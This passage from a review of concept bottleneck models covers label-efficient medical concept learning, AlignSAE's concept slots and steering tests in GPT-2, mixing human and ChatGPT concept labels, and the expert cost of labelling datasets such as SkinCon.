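The experiments also relied on more concept labels than those on the 340 images. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking concept F1 on separate validation sets of 1,000 to 5,000 images, which need concept labels too. A developer with only 340 labelled images would have to set some aside for validation or accept the default settings.

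### Harder medical concepts

The skin-lesion result is encouraging, but Derma's seven concepts are diagnoses, so the result does not show that 340 images are enough to teach a model to recognize visual features such as streaks or dots.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested clinical features of this kind in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*. Their method, HyperCBM, also copies labels from similar images, and it shares information between related concepts. The table gives its results on the 22 SkinCon terms that appear in at least 50 images.

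| Training images with concept labels | Concept accuracy | Area under the ROC curve for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.1% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 88.3% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 89.9% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 90.4% | 0.62 |

With 1% of the labels on SkinCon, the model is right 86% of the time but ranks images no better than guessing. Using all the labels raises its ranking score only to 0.62, so a shortage of labels is not the main obstacle. The training set has only about 2,200 images. A stronger encoder might learn more from them, but VH-CBM has not been tried on this dataset.

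### Tying SAE features to labelled concepts

Human labels can also give SAE features fixed meanings. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one feature, called a slot, for each concept on a list and leaves the other features free.

Training has two stages. The first is ordinary SAE training without labels. The second adds three terms to the usual loss:

L = L_SAE + λ_align L_align + λ_⊥ L_⊥ + λ_val L_val

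L_align uses the labels to make the right slot the most active. L_⊥ penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, to keep information about a concept in its slot. L_val penalises errors by a small extra classifier that predicts the answer from the slots alone.

In the main test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were the types of fact a question could ask for, such as birth city or employer. Each concept was spread over hundreds or thousands of features after the first stage alone, but concentrated in about one after the second. In GPT-2's sixth layer, the right slot was the most active for every test question, and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording.

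To test whether the slots affect the model's answers, the researchers activated a different slot from the one the question called for. When they boosted the "university" slot during a question about a birth date, GPT-2 answered "Wesleyan University", the right university for that person. Leaving out each new term in turn shows what it contributes:

| Training | Right slot, unfamiliar wording | Successful swaps |
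|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91% | 85% |
| Without L_align | 17% | 5% |
| Without L_⊥ | 69% | 5% |
| Without L_val | 17% | 72% |

Guessing among six slots would be right 17% of the time. The 72% in the last row required a boost 50 times as strong as the full method needed. The paper's abstract gives a higher success rate, 94.8%, for the full method.

On questions that combine two facts, such as who is the classmate of someone's mentor, swaps with AlignSAE succeeded about four times as often as swaps with an ordinary SAE. They also succeeded more often than swaps with a linear probe, although the probe identified the concepts almost perfectly. A probe may therefore be enough for reading a concept, but AlignSAE is better at changing what the model does.

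The alignment comes mostly from the labels. The right slot was the most active for 97.0% of held-out questions when the researchers skipped the first, unlabelled stage, and for 95.4% when they included it. The first stage mainly made the features sparser and improved the reconstruction.

AlignSAE is not evidence that a few labels are enough, because every question came with a concept label from the program that generated it. The experiments covered only small lists of concepts and mostly artificial text. The paper also cautions that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from the training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. This limitation matters to auditors who want to know which concepts a model uses.

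### Mixing human and machine labels

Another option is to keep the human labels and let a language model label everything else. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* tested this in 2023 on film reviews, only 100 of which had human concept labels, and on restaurant reviews, many more of which had them. For each concept, such as acting or food, ChatGPT received three human-labelled examples and judged whether a new review was positive about the concept, was negative about it or didn't mention it. The table gives concept accuracy for models built on BERT, a language model from 2018.

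| Training labels | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 80.2% | 93.7% |
| Human and ChatGPT labels, treated alike | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| Human and ChatGPT labels, blended | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Labels from ChatGPT and three other language models helped when human labels were scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. The enlarged datasets also include concepts that ChatGPT proposed, such as "soundtrack", so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels.

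Blending repaired the damage by training the model on mixtures of two reviews, combining their internal representations, concept labels and answers in the same proportions. For example, if a review labeled positive for food (1) makes up 80% of the mixture and one labeled negative (0) makes up the other 20%, the target for food is 0.8. This discourages the model from fitting any single wrong label exactly.

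*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the uncertainty of each concept label from a language model and accounts for it when training the CBM. This should help with labels that have high uncertainty, but less with errors that the language model makes consistently and with high confidence.

Park and colleagues tested replacing the human labels altogether by asking ChatGPT which of the bird dataset's concepts apply to each species. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% with human labels. They report that ChatGPT's labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. This can't be ordinary agreement over all the labels, since always answering "absent" would score about 80%, so it may count only the concepts marked as present. Task accuracy fell only modestly despite the low agreement, which is another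 reason not to judge labels by task accuracy.

### What the labels cost

Human labels can be cheap for concepts that anyone can judge. *COCO Attributes* (Patterson and Hays, 2016) paid crowd workers about $7,240 to check 20,112 objects for 196 attributes each, with three workers per answer. At that rate, labelling the 4,800 bird training photographs for 112 concepts would cost about $990. The same work with GPT-4.1 would cost about $1,900 at the prices De Santis and colleagues paid for one image at a time, or $75 with images in grids. Crowd wages have probably risen since 2016, but a difference of a few hundred dollars would rarely decide whether a research project goes ahead.

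Specialist labels can be slow to collect. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that an expert needed nearly six months to mark biomedical concepts in 300 abstracts, while a set of language models processed more than 90,000 abstracts for under $150.

But labelling the training data is only part of the expense. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) separates fixed work from the time spent on each label in its budget for labelling sentiment in news articles. It assumes 40 hours of expert time, at €100 an hour, for writing and testing guidelines.

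The table applies those two figures to SkinCon's 3,230 images. The other assumptions are invented: a dermatologist takes three minutes to check an image for all 48 terms, and two dermatologists each label a test set of 500 images.

| Expert hours | Label all training images | Label 340 | Label none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and pilot | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Training labels | 136.5 | 17 | 0 |
| Test labels | 50 | 50 | 50 |
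| Total | 226.5 | 107 | 90 |
| Cost | €22,650 | €10,700 | €9,000 |

Machine labels for the images without human labels would add less than €500, even at GPT-4.1's price for labelling one image at a time. Having people label 340 images instead of all 2,730 saves more than half the money. Having them label none saves only another €1,700, because the developer still needs guidelines and a test set to check whether the concepts are right. Skipping those too would bring the spending close to zero, but the developer couldn't check whether the concept named "streaks" matches actual streaks in the images.

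### Work that still needs people

VH-CBM and AlignSAE both start from a fixed list of concepts, and someone has to decide what belongs on it, though machines can help with the first draft. For *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays collected descriptive words from newspaper articles and crowd workers, then cut the list to 196 by hand, removing words such as "stolen" that describe nothing visible. HyperCBM used a medical vision-language model to propose concepts for a new set of placenta scans, and two senior radiologists confirmed the final 45.

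People also have to label a test set, which should be a random sample of images. Suppose an encoder places lesions covered in hair close to lesions with streaks. VH-CBM would then predict streaks in the hairy lesions with low uncertainty, so it would be unlikely to select them for a dermatologist to label. Only labels on images chosen without using the model's uncertainty would reliably reveal the mistake.

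Rare concepts need separate attention because a small random sample contains few examples of them. Of SkinCon's 48 terms, 26 appear in fewer than 50 images, so a random sample of 340 images would include at most about five examples of each, and a test set of 500 would include at most about eight. A model with a true recall of only 70% would have about a 6% chance of finding all eight, so a model that found them all could still have recall that low.

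Machine scores can help people find more examples. A dermatologist could label a small set of images, half of which activate a pattern and half of which do not, like the sets De Santis and colleagues give GPT-4.1. This would still miss examples that the network does not recognise at all, so someone would have to find those another way, such as by searching patients' written records for the term.
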